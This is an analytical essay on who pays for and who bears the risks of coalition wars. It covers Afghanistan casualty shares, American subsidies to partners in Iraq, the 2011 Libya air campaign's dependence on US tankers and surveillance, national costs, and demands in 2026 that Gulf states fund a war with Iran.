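| Country | Deaths | Deaths per million people |
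|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,460 | 8 |
| Denmark | 43 | 8 |
| Georgia | 32 | 8 |
| Britain | 457 | 7 |
| Estonia | 9 | 7 |
| Canada | 158 | 5 |
| France | 90 | 1.4 |
| Italy | 53 | 0.9 |
| Germany | 59 | 0.7 |

Relative to population, Denmark lost eleven times as many soldiers as Germany, although Germany had one of the largest contingents. The United States lost far more soldiers than any other country, but its losses relative to population were about the same as those of Denmark and Georgia. Where the numbers are as small as Estonia's, a single week of heavy losses could have changed the ranking. But the gap between the top five countries and the bottom three is too wide to be due to chance, and it closely matches where their troops were deployed.

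Comparing what governments spent would miss most of the difference in the risks their troops faced in Afghanistan. A German soldier in the north and a Danish soldier in the more dangerous south might cost their governments similar amounts. Under the rule that costs lie where they fall, each government pays for its own troops wherever they serve, so the more dangerous province goes to whichever government is willing to take it.

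The United States did not apply the rule strictly to its partners. In 2009 and 2010 it was sending another 30,000 troops and wanted its allies to contribute 6,000 to 7,000 more, but many were lukewarm. Henke estimates that the United States spent about $9.4 billion on payments to coalition members between 2010 and 2015, an average of about $85,000 per foreign soldier per year. Most Eastern European participants received a subsidy. Officially, the money was meant to make their troops more capable and to offset political pressure on their governments to withdraw.

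Smaller payments of this kind also went to members of the peacekeeping force in Kosovo. France paid about $25 million over several years to keep some 450 Moroccans there, and the United States gave Armenia $850,000 in a single year for 35 soldiers.

### Iraq, 2003

Other governments had paid the United States in 1991, but in 2003 the payments went the other way. The United States invaded Iraq without clear authority from the Security Council, and many of its allies thought the war illegal or unwise. Germany and France opposed it openly. The United States therefore had no prospect of collecting billions on another tour.

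Forty-eight countries offered some kind of support, and 38 sent ground troops to Iraq at some point between 2003 and 2011. Many could not have taken part without help, which the United States provided mainly through two funds. Coalition Support Funds reimbursed partners' expenses, and the Lift and Sustain programme covered transport, food, housing and supplies. Henke puts American reimbursements at roughly $1.5 billion from 2003 to 2006, or about $17,000 per foreign soldier per year, though some countries received much more and others nothing.

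Poland had received just under $1 billion by March 2007. It commanded a multinational division in southern Iraq, and some of the money supported troops from eleven other countries in that division. The Pentagon explained that soldiers under Polish command should have the same logistical support as those under American command.

Radek Sikorski, who later became Poland's foreign minister, argued in 2004 that Poland's 2,500 soldiers in Iraq were saving the United States $900 million a year. He divided the monthly cost of the American occupation, $3.9 billion, by 130,000 American troops to get $30,000 per soldier a month. By his estimate this was a bargain for the United States, which was paying about $250 million a year. But the saving was that large only if the Pentagon would otherwise have sent one more American for every Pole. If it would have managed with fewer troops, the Poles saved it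 much less.

Other rewards were unrelated to the mission's costs. The United States offered $15 million each in military aid to the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania, and smaller sums to six other countries in the region. Three weeks before the invasion, it recognised Bulgaria as a market economy, which Bulgaria had wanted for years. It also reimbursed Bulgaria for money owed by Iraq.

The largest offer, made to Turkey, failed. The United States wanted to send a division through Turkey to attack Iraq from the north, and it offered the Turkish government either $4 billion in cash or a $34 billion loan at about half the market rate. It also offered $2 billion in military aid, $1 billion worth of oil from Turkey's allies in the region, and trade concessions. On 1 March 2003 more members of the Turkish parliament voted for the deployment than against it, but abstentions left the motion short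 of the required majority, and the attack through Turkey did not happen.

The payments did little to spread the danger. Americans made up more than nine in ten of the coalition soldiers who died in Iraq.

### Joining, staying and leaving

Although NATO's rule rewards staying out, 13 countries joined the air campaign over Kosovo, probably because their governments cared about a war in Europe and about their standing in the alliance.

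Flat payments affect countries differently because the cost of a soldier varies so much. The UN's basic rate was $1,410 a month per soldier when Henke wrote in 2019, or about $17,000 a year. By the estimates she cites, this was more than three times the ordinary annual cost of a Bangladeshi soldier but only an eighth of the cost of an American one. Service abroad costs more than service at home, so Bangladesh's margin was smaller than this suggests. A fund like the one for East Timor can therefore bring in poorer countries cheaply, but it would hardly change a rich country's decision.

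A leading state that negotiates payments with each partner can recruit almost any state open to persuasion, but this also encourages partners to bargain. South Korea would contribute substantially in Iraq only if the United States changed its position in talks about North Korea's nuclear programme, and in Henke's account it largely got its way. Poland hoped for reconstruction contracts and visa-free travel to the United States, and supposedly lost interest in the war when it got neither. Subsidies also could not stop a newly elected government from withdrawing its troops. Spain withdrew its 1,300 soldiers in 2004, within weeks of a change of government.

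The Afghan figures don't fit well with some critics' suspicion that paid contingents avoid risk to protect their profit, for example through caveats on how their troops may be used. Henke sets out this argument without settling it. Germany paid its own costs and kept its soldiers in the quieter north. Georgia, which received American training and equipment, sent its troops to Helmand, in the south, and lost about as many soldiers per head of population as the United States. Georgia wanted to join NATO and had recently fought a war with Russia, so it had reasons beyond the money to show that it was a useful ally.

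States also left because they bore too much of the danger. The Dutch government fell in February 2010 in a dispute over whether to keep troops in the southern province of Uruzgan, and the troops came home that year. Canada's parliament agreed in 2008 to stay in Kandahar only if an ally sent about 1,000 more soldiers to fight there and Canada could obtain helicopters and drones for its troops. Canada ended its combat mission in 2011.

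## What did the Libya campaign of 2011 need from the United States?

In the Kosovo campaign of 1999, the United States flew most of the sorties. In Libya it gave up command after 12 days, and European aircraft then did most of the bombing. They relied on American help with refuelling, surveillance, targeting, electronic warfare and rescue. Military planners call these capabilities enablers, because strike aircraft cannot operate for long without them.

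### The American opening

French fighters made the first strikes on the afternoon of 19 March 2011, against Libyan troops approaching the rebel city of Benghazi. The allies had agreed to let the French go in several hours early. American and British forces followed with cruise missiles, aimed mainly at air defences and command posts. Ritchie reports in *UK Air Power in Operation Unified Protector, Libya 2011* that these attacks effectively grounded Libya's air force within 48 hours.

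Defense Secretary Robert Gates told Congress on 31 March that the United States supplied most of the aircraft, firepower and logistics in this phase (Parrish, *Gates Outlines U.S. Role as NATO Takes Libya Mission*, 2011). But much of the American effort was improvised. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lessons From Libya* (2011) reports that stealth bombers took off from Missouri six hours before the order to attack was signed.

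The US Air Force put together a fleet of 34 tankers from regular, reserve and National Guard units, which delivered more than 17 million pounds of fuel in 13 days. The coalition needed so much fuel because its aircraft flew long distances. Some American fighters had their home base in Britain, and a sortie from Europe lasted eight hours on average and needed five refuellings for one hour over the target area.

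The large American radar and surveillance aircraft arrived only after the first strikes, as Greenleaf (2013) notes in *The Air War in Libya*. Until then, fighter crews had to judge for themselves whether a bomb was likely to hurt civilians.

### The handover to NATO

NATO took command on 31 March, and the first days went badly. The United States barred its combat aircraft from attacking ground targets on the first day and suspended the intelligence it had been supplying through the air base at Ramstein in Germany. Bad weather disrupted other countries' flights. Meanwhile Qadhafi's forces drove the rebels back through the town of Brega, until coalition aircraft, again including American ones, stopped them on 1 April.

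Ritchie thinks the coalition might have pushed Qadhafi's troops back further without this interruption. Brega stayed in the regime's hands until late August. The American restrictions don't fully explain this, because the weather was poor and the rebels were inexperienced, but the episode was the closest the campaign came to a test of fighting without the United States.

On 7 April the United States withdrew its ground-attack aircraft, although it later supplied armed Predator drones. France, Britain, Italy and Belgium committed more aircraft, which let NATO plan for about 50 ground-attack sorties a day.

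NATO flew over 26,500 sorties, about 9,700 of them strike sorties, in the seven months from the handover to 31 October. Phinney (2014), in *Reflections on Operation Unified Protector*, counts 218 daily flying plans, so NATO averaged about 122 sorties a day, 44 of them strike sorties. The Kosovo campaign had averaged nearly 490 sorties a day over a much smaller territory.

### One strike, step by step

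Suppose a British Tornado flies from Gioia del Colle, in southern Italy, to attack a rocket launcher near the port of Misrata. The steps in this example are based on accounts of how NATO worked.

The Tornado's orders come from NATO's air operations centre at Poggio Renatico, in northern Italy. They send it to an area at a certain time, often without an assigned target, because rocket launchers move. The air commander, Lieutenant General Ralph Jodice, is American, and so are many of the targeting specialists.

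Surveillance aircraft searched for targets. The United States supplied a Rivet Joint, which intercepts radio signals; a JSTARS, whose radar tracks vehicles; and two Predator drones. Britain supplied its own radar aircraft, the Sentinel. France contributed a patrol aircraft and an unarmed drone, and Italy another drone.

Before the crew can attack, the operations centre must confirm what the target is, apply the rules of engagement and estimate the damage to anything nearby. NATO largely adopted the American method for estimating this damage, and American specialists eventually joined the operations staff to help with the estimates. Britain's representative at the centre can also stop the Tornado from taking part.

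The Tornado may refuel from one of Britain's three VC10 tankers, but the United States provides most of the refuelling capacity. American Growlers, which jam radar, and F-16s equipped to attack air defences help protect it from the larger anti-aircraft missiles. Jamming radar does little against shoulder-fired heat-seeking missiles, so the crew flies high, which makes the target harder to identify.

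Britain supplies the weapons, in this case Brimstone, a small guided missile built to destroy armoured vehicles. A Predator may mark the target with a laser, as American drones regularly did for other countries' jets. The crew can hold fire if civilians appear, and one crew steered a bomb away after releasing it because a civilian was approaching the target.

If the Tornado went down, American helicopters would search for its crew. They started from a base in Greece, four hours' flight away. To cover missions deep inside Libya, the United States put them aboard a British ship for two weeks and a French one for two days.

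After a strike, NATO had to establish what the missile had hit. The Tornado carried a targeting camera, and some Tornados also carried reconnaissance pods, which photographed nearly 48,000 points of interest during the campaign. The Sentinel could detect changes at a site between flights. Reporting could go wrong even when the pictures were not in doubt. Early in the campaign, the staff at Poggio postponed a strike, but a reporting cell at Izmir, in Turkey, missed the change and listed the target as struck. NATO published the mistaken report the next morning, which revealed the target.

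A Danish or Norwegian strike would have needed more outside help than a British one, because neither country had tankers of its own.

### How large was the American share?

Published figures for the American share vary a lot. In late March, Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Vice Admiral William Gortney of the Pentagon's Joint Staff on American support as NATO was taking over. *U.S. Continues Missions to Support Libya No-fly Zone* (Garamone, 2011) reported figures for early April from Pentagon spokesman Colonel Dave Lapan. *United States Activities in Libya* (White House, 2011) covers the period up to mid-June, and *NATO's Lessons From Libya* (Jodice, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) gives a figure for the whole NATO campaign.

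| Given by | Period | Refuelling | Surveillance | All sorties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gortney | Late March | nearly 80% | almost 75% of hours | not given |
| Lapan | 1 to 12 April | 77% of sorties | 27% of sorties | 35% |
| White House | 31 March to mid-June | a majority | nearly 70% of "capabilities" | about 25% |
| Jodice | 31 March to 31 October | nearly 70% of capacity | not given | not given |

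The refuelling figures are fairly consistent. At the end of May, NATO (2011) counted over 40 tankers from seven nations, flying 35 to 40 sorties a day. But the other allies delivered much less fuel than the United States. One American wing provided more than 24 million gallons during the NATO campaign, according to Higgs's *Photo essay*. By weight, that is about seven times what Britain's VC10s delivered.

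The surveillance figures range from 27 to 75 percent because they measure different things. Gortney counted hours in the air, while Lapan counted flights, so a short trip by a European jet with a camera counted the same as a long patrol by a large American aircraft. The White House did not explain what it meant by "capabilities", which might include satellites and analysts. European countries probably flew most of the surveillance sorties after the handover but still depended on the United States for much of the intelligence.

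The American share of all sorties seems to have fallen from 35 percent to about 25 percent as the allies took over. On 11 June, however, the Los Angeles Times (2011) quoted Pentagon officials as saying American aircraft had flown 75 percent. Four days later the White House said the rest of the coalition had flown three quarters, so someone had probably swapped the American and allied shares.

In late March, Gortney put the American share of electronic warfare at 100 percent. Eleven American aircraft flew 97 sorties, or about 11 a day, from 4 to 12 April to suppress Libyan air defences. NATO was planning for about ten such sorties a day, which suggests the Americans were still flying nearly all of them. The American aircraft fired weapons only three times.

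### Running short of bombs

On 10 June, 11 weeks into the campaign, Gates complained in Brussels that many allies were running short of munitions and that the United States had to make up the difference. His speech (*Text of Speech by Robert Gates on the Future of NATO*, 2011) also praised Norway and Denmark, which had supplied 12 percent of the allied strike aircraft but hit about a third of the targets. Small air forces flying at that rate would use up their stocks quickly, especially since NATO used only precision weapons in Libya.

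Jodice later said that he never had to cancel or postpone a sortie for lack of the right munitions. This does not really contradict Gates. American replacements could have arrived before anyone ran out, and Jodice acknowledged that he had no part in the arms sales that supplied them to allies.

Britain used about 900 Paveway IV bombs over Libya and had to watch its supply of Brimstone missiles closely. It almost stopped firing Brimstone in Afghanistan in 2011. A country can therefore avoid running out of a weapon in one war by using less of it in another, and the figures for the first war will not show the shortage.

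### Running short of people

At the start, the staff shortage was more serious than the munitions shortage. In peacetime, about 94 people worked at Poggio, mostly policing NATO's airspace. Running an air campaign required roughly 400, and Phinney says the air headquarters never received more than 75 percent of the staff it requested. It could not plan around the clock, so people worked longer days instead.

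Governments made this worse by treating the campaign as an ordinary posting. Jodice wanted people for at least 45 days, but many arrived late and left early. Some NATO staff still took their summer leave and earned overtime at peacetime rates because their governments would not let the alliance declare an emergency.

The headquarters also lacked people who could identify targets from raw intelligence. Identifying a target requires recent pictures, knowledge of what a building is for, and an estimate of the damage a particular bomb would do to the street outside. Few allies trained people to do this, and the United States did not immediately send its own specialists.

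NATO's northern air headquarters at Ramstein then lent Poggio an American intelligence colonel, who used her personal contacts to find others. Some were reservists who had to arrange their own funding and orders. She also sent a blunt email about the consequences of the lack of American support, which spread through the Pentagon, and more help followed. This suggests that the missing specialists existed and that the difficulty was getting governments to release them.

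British officers also helped to solve the problem. Attacks on buildings normally took a long time to clear, and in July the officers developed a faster way of preparing them. NATO had been clearing about seven planned targets a week, but from 18 July it could clear twice as many in a morning.

The shortage of surveillance aircraft was harder to fix because the war in Afghanistan was using so many. Jodice thought he needed three or four airborne radar aircraft over Libya at once, but he had one. Several of the other large surveillance aircraft flew no more than eight hours a day, so NATO had its full range of surveillance for only about a third of the day. Partly for this reason, he said, probably no more than four fighters were ever using weapons over Libya at once.

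### Could Europe have fought without the Americans?

In *Precision and Purpose*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Mueller (2015) argues that the other allies could not have run the campaign as it happened without a major American role. They could still have attempted an air intervention, but it would have been smaller, less discriminating and probably much more costly.

The refuelling figures allow a rough estimate of how much smaller the campaign would have been without the United States. If Europe and the other partners had been left with 30 percent of the refuelling capacity, and strike sorties had fallen in proportion, NATO would have flown about 13 a day instead of 44, or some 2,900 over seven months instead of 9,700.

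This estimate is probably too low. Some of the American fuel went to American aircraft, which would not have been there. The Europeans could also have saved fuel by flying more aircraft from Sicily, Crete or ships, though nearby bases had limited room. Jodice suggested that Sigonella, in Sicily, could not have held everyone.

A NATO planner told the Carnegie Endowment (2013) that the alliance also held back because it feared killing civilians, and struck only 30 percent of its planned targets for this reason. With less surveillance, a European coalition would have been unsure about even more targets, and would have had to attack fewer of them or accept more mistakes. It would probably have attacked fewer, because NATO's governing council had demanded no civilian casualties.

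The added losses are harder to estimate. The coalition lost no one in the campaign. An American F-15E crashed on 21 March because of a technical fault, but both crew members survived. Without the American missiles and jammers, European pilots would have faced more working air defences. But Mueller thinks the planners overestimated these defences and that the large opening salvo of American cruise missiles was poor value for money. The Europeans could perhaps have managed with fewer missiles and lost a few aircraft.

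Even one loss could have mattered politically. On 18 June a shoulder-fired missile nearly hit a British Apache helicopter, and commanders became more cautious about using the Apaches, which flew only 22 of their 44 planned missions. If a near miss made commanders this cautious, governments might not have continued the campaign for months after losing several crews, particularly without American rescue helicopters.

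The most urgent task was stopping the advance on Benghazi. French aircraft began that before the American missiles landed, but they knew American support was hours away. A purely European force might have saved the city but lacked the strength to do much else.

Such a force is less likely to have brought down Qadhafi by October. Ritchie describes both sides as stretched to their limits in the last week of July, with some countries already withdrawing aircraft they could not sustain. A campaign at even half the strength might well have failed then. But the rebels who opened the way to Tripoli came from the western mountains, where NATO had given them little air support in the spring. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and France had armed and trained them outside the NATO operation, and much of that help could have continued without the United States.

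All these estimates assume that the same countries would have taken part, but Mueller is certain that some would not have joined a coalition without the United States.

### Dependence or a division of labour?

Gates argued that Libya showed the allies had neglected their armed forces. A centre designed to handle more than 300 sorties a day was struggling to launch about 150, against a weak opponent close to Europe. He said that many of the allies who stayed out did so because they lacked the equipment. On his account, the shortage of enablers partly explains why more allies did not take part.

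Stéphane Abrial, a French general, similarly said that Europe's air forces could not have been as effective without heavy American support, and that the United States could have crippled a European operation by staying out. Ritchie thinks no other single ally could have filled the gaps, although several might have by pooling what they had.

Mueller answers that NATO was meant to tie American defence to Europe's and has never been designed to fight without the United States. If one ally supplies the tankers and others do the bombing, it isn't obvious that anyone has failed. By June, European aircraft were flying the overwhelming majority of strike sorties, and all 20 ships enforcing the arms embargo were European or Canadian. Few European aircraft could bomb precisely over Kosovo in 1999, but by 2011 even the smallest air forces in the campaign could, and American commanders told Mueller's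 team that these small forces had impressed them.

The arrangement also suited the United States, which spent somewhat more than $1 billion and left most of the bombing to others after the first weeks. This reduced the danger to American pilots, though the crews suppressing air defences still had to fly where Libyan forces could shoot at them.

The division of labour in Libya worked, but the two sides were not equally dependent on each other. The United States could have replaced the European bombers, as it showed in March, while the Europeans could not have replaced the American tankers and surveillance aircraft in time. This gave Washington something close to a veto. Mueller acknowledges this danger and favours more European investment because the United States has not always been right about when to go to war.

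After the campaign, NATO discussed a goal that no member should provide more than half of any capability, but its members had not agreed to it by 2013. The United States had provided far more than half of the refuelling for the campaign.

### What Europe has acquired since

Europe has made the most progress with tankers. Britain and France have replaced their old ones with converted Airbus A330 airliners. Germany, the Netherlands and several smaller countries share a fleet of the same aircraft, based mainly at Eindhoven, and Sweden and Denmark joined them in 2025. So some of the countries that needed American tankers in 2011 can now use a European fleet.

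Surveillance has improved less evenly. NATO now operates five large surveillance drones from Sigonella, and Britain has bought three Rivet Joints, but all of these aircraft are American designs that rely on American suppliers. Britain retired its Sentinels in 2021, ten years after their success in Libya saved them from an earlier cut. In electronic warfare, Germany is adapting some of its Eurofighters to jam and attack air defences, but Europe still has few aircraft that can do what the Growlers did in 2011.

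## Who paid for the Libya campaign, and who stayed out?

Every country that flew missions over Libya paid for its own aircraft, crews and bombs. NATO did not track what its members spent, according to *U.S. spends $2 billion total on Libya operations* (2011), so the only national figures are those that governments chose to publish. The table lists five of them, converted at 2011 exchange rates.

| Country | Published figure | In US dollars | What it covers |
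|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | Pentagon spending to the end of September |
| France | €300–350 million | about $450 million | Defence minister's estimate of the extra cost |
| Britain | £212 million | about $340 million | Extra running costs and replacement of munitions |
| Italy | about €200 million | about $280 million | Money budgeted for the first six months |
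| Canada | about C$100 million | about $100 million | Extra cost only |

Canada also published a full cost of about C$350 million, which includes pay and upkeep that it would have spent anyway.

Flying hours and bombs dropped give a rough estimate of what Denmark and Norway spent. Mueller records 4,716 flying hours and 923 guided bombs for Denmark, and 3,122 hours and 588 bombs for Norway. If an hour in an F-16 cost $10,000 to $20,000 and a bomb $30,000, Denmark spent $75 million to $120 million and Norway $50 million to $80 million. The campaign probably added less than this to their spending, since the pilots would have done some of this flying in training.

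The seven countries together spent about $2.4 billion. The United States paid a little under half of that, although its aircraft flew only about a quarter of the sorties after NATO took over. One reason is that it fired 192 of the 199 cruise missiles launched from the sea in the first ten days. Those 192 missiles cost over $1 million each and made up about a fifth of American spending.

### Why the American and British figures kept changing

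In May 2011 Defense Secretary Gates put the American cost at about $750 million and said the Pentagon was "having to eat that one", Inside Defense reported. The White House then gave a figure of $715.9 million up to 3 June, including humanitarian aid. *NATO Airpower Costly But Effective Over Libya*, from the aviation news service AIN, put the cost at $820 million by late August. CBS News' *Libya mission cost U.S. more than $1 billion* put Pentagon spending at $1.1 billion through September, excluding spending by the State Department, the CIA and other agencies. A rise of $280 million in about a month is hard to believe, so the August figure was probably out of date. Vice President Joe Biden said the United States had spent $2 billion, but it isn't clear what else he was counting.

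The United States also sold its allies $220 million worth of weapons, fuel and technical help. As in 1991, allies paid Washington, but this time they paid to supply their own forces rather than to fund American ones.

The Obama administration paid for the campaign by cutting lower-priority support work and some peacetime flying, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and didn't ask Congress for new money. In GAO's terms, the campaign had an incremental cost of over $1 billion but almost no funding requirement. This was possible because the sum was small by the Pentagon's standards. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate of $6.7 billion a month for the war in Afghanistan, so the whole Libya campaign cost about as much as five days there.

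Britain paid from a Treasury reserve outside the core defence budget. Its estimates moved around too:

| Source of the figure | Operations | Munitions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence secretary, June 2011 (for six months) | £120 million | up to £140 million | up to £260 million |
| Defence secretary, October 2011 | £160 million | £140 million | £300 million |
| Defence secretary, December 2011 | £145 million | £67 million | £212 million |
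| Later answer to Parliament | £120 million | £114 million | £234 million |

The first three rows come from *Thursday 8th December 2011*, a statement by the British defence secretary (Hammond, 2011), and the last comes from *Question to the Ministry of Defence* (Parallel Parliament). Hammond's figure is what Britain would spend on new munitions, while the later figure is the value of the weapons it had fired. Britain evidently did not plan to replace all of those weapons.

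Unofficial estimates were much higher. The Fleet Air Arm Officers' Association's *SDSR* (2011) reproduces a Guardian article in which the analyst Francis Tusa put the cost of British air and sea operations at up to £950 million. His figure probably includes much of what the forces would have cost in peacetime.

### Who flew the strikes

NATO published daily sortie totals but did not break them down by country. In August 2011 the political scientist Stephen Saideman compiled the figures that governments had released and compared each with NATO's total for about the same date. The method was reasonable, but the dates ranged from May to August and the governments were not all counting the same thing. For example, he compared Denmark's count of bombs dropped with NATO's total for sorties.

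His list gave Britain 10 percent of strike sorties, but by the end of the campaign Britain had flown about 2,100 of NATO's 9,658, or 22 percent. The next table uses later figures. The shares for every country except Britain and Canada also include the 952 strike sorties flown in the first 12 days, before NATO took command. The defence budgets of France, Britain and Canada are approximate.

| Country | Strike sorties | Share | Guided weapons used | Defence budget ($ billion) | Weapons per $ billion |
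|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3,100 | 29% | 1,140 | 55 | 21 |
| Britain | 2,100 | 22% | 1,400 | 60 | 23 |
| Denmark | 1,288 | 12% | 923 | 4.5 | 205 |
| Canada | 950 | 10% | 700 | 20 | 35 |
| Belgium | 620 | 6% | 473 | 5.5 | 86 |
| Norway | 615 | 6% | 588 | 7.2 | 82 |

These figures are still not perfectly comparable, because the French weapons count stops in September and leaves out helicopters, and the small air forces' sortie counts include a few air patrols. The United States flew at least 1,264 strike sorties, or about 12 percent, but its count stops at the end of June. By 30 July, Italy had flown 1,645 of NATO's 17,023 sorties of all kinds, just under 10 percent.

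Denmark stands out by any of these measures. With six F-16s, it dropped about two thirds as many guided weapons as Britain. Norway's 6 percent is misleadingly low because its aircraft left at the end of July. Until then, they averaged about 4.6 bombs a day, slightly more than Denmark's 4.1. Both governments made clear which targets were acceptable and let their officers at headquarters approve them, so their pilots could act quickly.

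Belgium had six F-16s in Afghanistan in 2011 and the Netherlands had four, while Denmark and Norway had none. Comparing contributions to Libya with national budgets therefore makes Denmark and Norway look somewhat better than they should. The head of the Danish air staff thought Belgian, Dutch or Norwegian pilots could have matched his if their governments had given them the same opportunity.

### Limited contributions

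The Netherlands also sent six F-16s, and its defence budget was two and a half times Denmark's. But its government barred them from attacking ground targets and would let them fly only under NATO command. The Dutch had a minority government, and the previous one had collapsed over Afghanistan. From mid-May, Dutch pilots used their targeting cameras to watch the front lines around Misrata and later Tripoli, and sent what they saw to NATO's planners. Although it would not bomb targets itself, the Netherlands gave Denmark bomb bodies and fuzes when Danish stocks ran low.

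Spain also limited its fighters to enforcing the no-fly zone, though it sent a tanker and ships as well.

Belgium's caretaker government lacked the authority to go to war without parliament's approval. On 18 March parliament voted unanimously to take part, and nine days later Belgian aircraft were bombing Libyan airfields.

Turkey at first objected to a NATO role. France wanted a group of willing countries to direct the operation, partly to limit the influence of reluctant allies such as Turkey, according to *NATO's Intervention in Libya* (Sherwood, 2021). Turkey then accepted NATO command and sent warships to enforce the arms embargo. It also had tankers near Libya but let them refuel only Turkish aircraft. On 7 October a shortage of tankers forced Belgium to cancel two missions. Turkish tankers could have refuelled Belgian F-16s, so this restriction may have prevented some NATO strikes.

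Italy's most valuable contribution was its bases. It reportedly threatened to close them, and its airspace, unless NATO took command, a move France opposed. NATO took over within days, though Britain and the United States were also pressing for this. As with Saudi Arabia in 1991, supplying bases seems to have brought more influence than supplying money. Supplying bases also cost money. The company running the civilian side of Trapani airport in Sicily claimed damages, and the Italian government promised it €10 million. Britain paid at least £10 million to use Gioia del Colle.

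### Germany and Poland

Germany and Poland asked not to take part militarily. Sherwood attributes Germany's decision largely to its heavy commitment in Afghanistan and public frustration with fighting abroad.

After abstaining at the UN, Germany withdrew its crews from NATO's shared radar aircraft. It then offered crews for the same type of aircraft over Afghanistan, which eased the strain on its allies. The German air force also provided meals for the Dutch detachment in Sardinia and once flew in supplies for it.

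Germany's allies complained that it had let them down. Germany expected the operation to go badly and might well have stayed out even if its absence had stopped the campaign, so it wasn't quite free riding. Its withdrawal of crews from a shared fleet is harder to defend, because it made the operation more difficult for allies that had counted on those crews.

### Qatar and the United Arab Emirates

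Qatar and the United Arab Emirates sent a small number of fighter jets, which flew alongside French, Norwegian and other aircraft. The jets' political value was far out of proportion to their number. Belgium would intervene only with a UN mandate, a clear need and regional support, and Norway cited the Arab League's request for a no-fly zone in its formal decision to take part.

Qatar also took risks on the ground in Libya that most NATO members refused. It helped arm and train the rebels, and its chief of staff said in October 2011 that it had hundreds of soldiers there.

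Even so, Saideman's point that the rebels bore nearly all the risk is hard to dispute, because the coalition lost nobody while thousands of Libyans died.

### Was Gates right about the allies?

In his speech in Brussels on 10 June, Gates complained about the allies' lack of will as well as their shortages. Every NATO member had voted for the Libya mission, he said, but fewer than half had taken part and fewer than a third were willing to strike. He was right about the strikes, since eight of the 28 members dropped weapons. The American share of NATO's defence spending had risen from about half during the Cold War to over 75 percent. If this continued, he warned, Congress would lose patience and the alliance would face a "dim, if not dismal" future.

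Norway was willing to fight, but on the day of the speech it announced that it would withdraw its aircraft by 1 August because an air force of its size could not keep up the effort.

Gates's explanation that absent allies lacked equipment surely holds for the Baltic states, which had no fighters. But Saideman notes that some of the allies that did not strike, including Germany, Poland, Spain, Greece and Turkey, had enough aircraft to do as much as those that did. The Dutch had the same aircraft as the Danes but did not bomb, and more defence spending would not have changed that.

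Brookings' *Libya, a Model of Fighting Together that Worked* gives a more favourable view. France and Britain had pushed for the intervention while Washington hesitated, and President Obama had told them he would take part but not lead. The paper argues that it was therefore right for the Europeans to do most of the fighting, and that letting them lead operations they wanted would encourage them to do more for themselves.

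That defence is convincing for France and Britain, which carried much of the burden, but less so for the alliance as a whole. Denmark and Norway had not led the push for war, but they fought harder for their size than the countries that had. The United States had not wanted to lead, yet it paid nearly half the cost.

### Could Libya or the Arab states have paid?

Before the campaign began, Senator Richard Lugar suggested asking the Arab League governments that wanted a no-fly zone to pay for it, citing the Gulf War as a precedent. Others in Congress wanted to use Libyan money, of which the United States had frozen more than $30 billion, almost thirty times what the campaign cost the Pentagon.

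Neither idea got far. No Arab government depended on the outcome in Libya as Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had in the Gulf War. Qatar and the Emirates were already paying for their own part in the war. Washington also had little reason to press them, since it had only about $1 billion to recover.

The Security Council promised in Resolution 1973 that the frozen money would go to the Libyan people as soon as possible. Using it to reimburse foreign air forces would have been hard to reconcile with that promise, and would have taken money from the rebels those air forces were helping. Even Iraq never had to pay the 1991 coalition's military costs. In August 2011 the UN let the United States release $1.5 billion for aid, fuel and the new authorities' other needs, and in September the Security Council eased the freeze.

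### Who paid for order afterwards?

In 1999 the Europeans supplied most of the peacekeepers in Kosovo. Brookings hoped they would also take the lead in Libya after the war, but no peacekeeping force arrived. Resolution 1973 ruled out foreign occupation, Libya's new leaders did not want foreign troops, and no government was eager to send any. The UN set up a small political mission instead. Libya's oil wealth also made it easy to assume the country could pay for its own recovery.

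Middle East Eye's *UK spent 13 times more money bombing Libya than rebuilding it* compares the House of Commons Library's figure of £320 million for the British campaign with £25 million for stabilisation projects. Using Hammond's figure of £212 million for the campaign, and adding Britain's £15 million in humanitarian aid to the stabilisation spending, reduces the ratio to about five to one.

Libya had plenty of money once its oil exports resumed, so money may not have been the main problem. But it had no government able to disarm the militias that had won the war. Paying militiamen as members of the security forces gave them an income without putting them under government control. Foreign troops might have helped, though they might also have become targets, as in Iraq.

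By 2014 Libya was in another civil war. Much of the burden fell on its neighbours and on countries that had not planned for it. Weapons and fighters from Libya strengthened an insurgency in Mali, where France sent troops in 2013. Migration from Libya to Italy dropped from 5,006 people in August 2011 to 62 in September, after Tripoli fell, and then stopped for a time. But in 2014 more than 150,000 people reached Italy by sea, most of them from Libya.

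## Can a state that goes to war without its partners bill them afterwards?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, calling it a pre-emptive war against the country's nuclear and missile programmes. Iran fired back at Israel and at Arab states with American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. In 2011 the United States had paid its own costs in Libya, which came to $1.1 billion. The Iran war cost more than forty times as much, and President Donald Trump came to insist that the countries he had protected would repay all of it.

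### From a suggestion to a demand

On 30 March, a month into the war, a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, whether Arab countries would help to pay for it. *‘Quite interested’: Trump may ask Arab countries to fund Iran war* (Erickson, Jones and Psaledakis) quotes her as saying that Trump had the idea and would probably say more about it. According to The Zambian Observer's *Trump Interested in Asking Arab Countries to Help Fund the War* (2026), the reporter mentioned what Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had paid in 1991. If that thinly sourced account is right, the reporter made the comparison with 1991 and Leavitt merely went along with it.

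In early June the administration was planning to give the Gulf states money. Iran had just attacked Kuwait and Bahrain, and an unnamed source said Washington would try to use Iranian assets to repair any further damage in the Gulf. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also told a team to assess the damage already done, according to Arab News' *US eyes Iranian assets for Gulf allies’ reconstruction, source says* (2026).

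Five weeks later, on 13 July, Trump told journalists that the same states should reimburse the United States for protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Times of Oman's *Trump says Gulf nations must pay US for Hormuz security* (2026). The Hitavada's *Trump wants Gulf allies to pay for US security* (2026) reports that he named Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait as countries that benefited. He also announced a 20 percent fee on cargo passing through the strait, but dropped it a day later and said that the Gulf states would make trade and investment deals instead.

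The strait carried roughly 20 million barrels of oil a day before the war. At $100 a barrel, the 20 percent fee on that traffic would have raised $400 million a day, enough to cover the Pentagon's July estimate of the war's cost in about three months. But exporters would have tried to pass the fee on to their customers, many of them in Asia, so the five states Trump had named would not have paid all of it.

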